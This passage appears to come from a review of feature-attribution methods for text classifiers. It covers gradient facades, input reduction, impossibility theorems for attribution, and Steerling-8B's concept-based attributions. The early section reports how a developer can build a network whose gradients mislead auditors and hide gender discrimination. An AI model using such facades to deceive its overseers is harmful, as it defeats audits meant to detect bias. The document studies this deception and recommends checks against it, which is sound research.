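| Gradient times input, film reviews | 13.9% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Integrated gradients, film reviews | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.7% |
| Gradient times input, sentence pairs | 5.1% | 79.2% | 94.0% |
| Integrated gradients, sentence pairs | 4.0% | 3.9% | 6.2% |

Here, gradient times input is the absolute value, calculated from the loss.

A facade could also hide discrimination. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data in which female surgeons and male physicians were rare. Gender pronouns scored 15% above the average word on gradient times input. After they added the facade from the film-review task, the pronouns scored 56% below average, although accuracy hardly changed. Integrated gradients still gave the pronouns above-average scores.

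Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance of integrated gradients to implementation invariance. This can't be the full explanation, because plain gradients are also identical for two networks that compute exactly the same function. But two nearly identical functions can have very different derivatives at a single point. Integrated gradients average the derivatives along a line, which lets the facade's steep rises and falls at least partly cancel. The last column shows that this protection is limited.

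The gradients are correct for the merged network, so the explanation is wrong only if someone treats them as the reasons for the network's predictions. The developer is also at fault for building the network to produce misleading gradients. The experiment shows that deliberate deception is possible, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces misleading gradients.

An auditor could fine-tune the network to try to remove a facade, but would then be examining a different network. Wang and colleagues recommend using several analysis methods that are as different as possible. Deleting the highlighted stop words and rerunning the classifier would be a simple check for this facade.

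Agreement between similar methods is weaker evidence. In the GPT-2 experiment by Xie and Al-Moubayed, SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), integrated gradients and gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured sizes of effects inside the model. Some of this mismatch may be a real difference between two models, because the scores explained a small classifier trained on GPT-2's activations, while the measured effects were on GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

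### Texts reduced to nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, describe a method called input reduction. It scores each word's importance by gradient times input, deletes the lowest-scoring word, and repeats both steps as long as the prediction stays the same. They also searched over several possible deletions at each step to find even shorter texts.

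The remaining words were often meaningless, even though they should be the evidence for the prediction. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", a question-answering model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions shrank to an average of 2.3 words. People's scores on this task fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100 when they saw only the reduced questions, which they found hardly more sensible than randomly shortened ones. Feng and colleagues obtained similar results with sentiment classifiers.

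They mostly blame the models, which had never learned to be less confident when a text lacked the necessary information. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", gradient times input ranked "Broncos" lowest, even though the passage described two teams. Without that word, the model gave the same answer with almost the same confidence, so the low score was faithful even though it looked implausible. The two-word network behaves similarly, becoming more confident that the text is positive when "not good" is reduced to "good".

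The reduced texts may also reflect patterns in the data. When Feng and colleagues gave a second model sentence pairs that had been reduced using the first, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Earlier research had found that the second sentence in this dataset often gives away the label by itself. If both models learned such shortcuts, the remaining words can be evidence of what the models use, even when those words make no sense to a reader.

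Word scores were also unstable from one step to the next. In one question, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. These scores came from deleting each word in turn, so the instability is not limited to gradients. Feng and colleagues conclude that scores that imply a simple weighted sum can mislead when a model combines words non-linearly. The explanation is partly at fault because it leaves out the interactions between words.

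Fine-tuning the models to be uncertain about the shortened texts reduced the problem. The average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and human performance on these questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The model's score on full questions did not fall. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not produce these gains, so they came from training on the specific texts that had exposed the overconfidence.

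### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what people can learn about a model from some attributions. The main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

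A feature's attribution under a complete method does not show whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose two models each take a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. The first model outputs x/2. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 2. Both outputs change from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both models. But increasing x slightly from 2 raises the first output and lowers the second.

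The theorem extends this to any two local behaviors that someone might want to tell apart. Suppose a test uses only the attribution to decide whether an output is rising or falling. Its specificity is how often it correctly recognises a rising model, and its sensitivity is how often it correctly recognises a falling one, both in the worst case over all the models considered. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

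Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around its actual value, and some baseline values must lie outside the neighborhood of interest. Second, the set of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

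The theorem shows that, without further assumptions about the model, complete and linear methods cannot guarantee that their scores reveal local behavior. Some attributions may still be correct, and complete and linear methods can exist. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but this is inaccurate because integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements.

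A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments included no text classifiers, and results for single pixels are a poor guide to results for words.

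Gradients can still reliably detect sensitivity to a sufficiently small change. Bias-free ReLU networks do not meet the theorem's second condition, because their output must scale with their input. In these networks, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input, so dividing the attribution by a nonzero input value recovers the derivative.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model repeatedly. Their test samples n values of a feature and checks whether any of them changes the output by more than ε. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the feature varies within a distance δ, the test raises no false alarms and has:

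sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs give a sensitivity of about 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and an example with ten features needs roughly 20,000.

To find out what happens when one particular word is missing, a researcher only needs to remove it and run the classifier once. Attribution is more useful for choosing which of many possible deletions to try.

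*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that attributing to groups can avoid the problem. This supports scoring phrases as well as words, since separate phrase scores can show interactions that are not visible in additive word scores.

### Training models for faithful attribution

Most attribution methods explain models that were trained without regard to explanation. Madsen and colleagues, at the AI developer Guide Labs, propose training the model so that its attributions predict the effects of specified changes. They set two main conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict the observed effect within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included the kind of change being tested. Gradients can fail the first condition when the change is large, and deletion tests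 can fail the second when they use a replacement the model was never trained to handle.

The language model Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and learned to fill in masked words, so a mask is a familiar sign of missing information. Just before the output, the model represents the text through more than 33,000 named concepts, a set of unnamed concepts, and a remainder. The contributions of these parts add up exactly to the score for each possible output word. A concept's contribution is its hidden value times its effective weight to the output, so removing the concept at that point would change the score by exactly that amount. The contribution does not show which input words activated the concept.

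Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models trained with the same approach, interpretability improved on all four of the developers' measures as computation increased. These measures cover how well the model detects concepts, how separate named and unnamed concepts are, how much of the output comes from concepts, and whether each concept points to related words.

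None of the four measures tests whether the scores for input words predict the effect of masking those words. Madsen and colleagues define a word's attribution as that effect but calculate it with integrated gradients, using the mask's embedding as the baseline. The model was trained on the two ends of the line between the mask and the word, but not on the mixtures between them, although Madsen and colleagues describe the line as a path through states on which the model was trained. The method is also complete and linear, so a familiar baseline alone does not remove the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Masking each word in turn would measure the effect directly, but would take one extra run of the model per word.

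Madsen and colleagues credit earlier work with using masks during fine-tuning, which would take less computation for an ordinary text classifier. The earlier objection to fine-tuning a classifier only for a test does not apply if the fine-tuned classifier is also the one in use. Researchers could then compare gated path scores, gradients and integrated gradients with the measured effect of masking each word, using texts that the classifier had learned to process.
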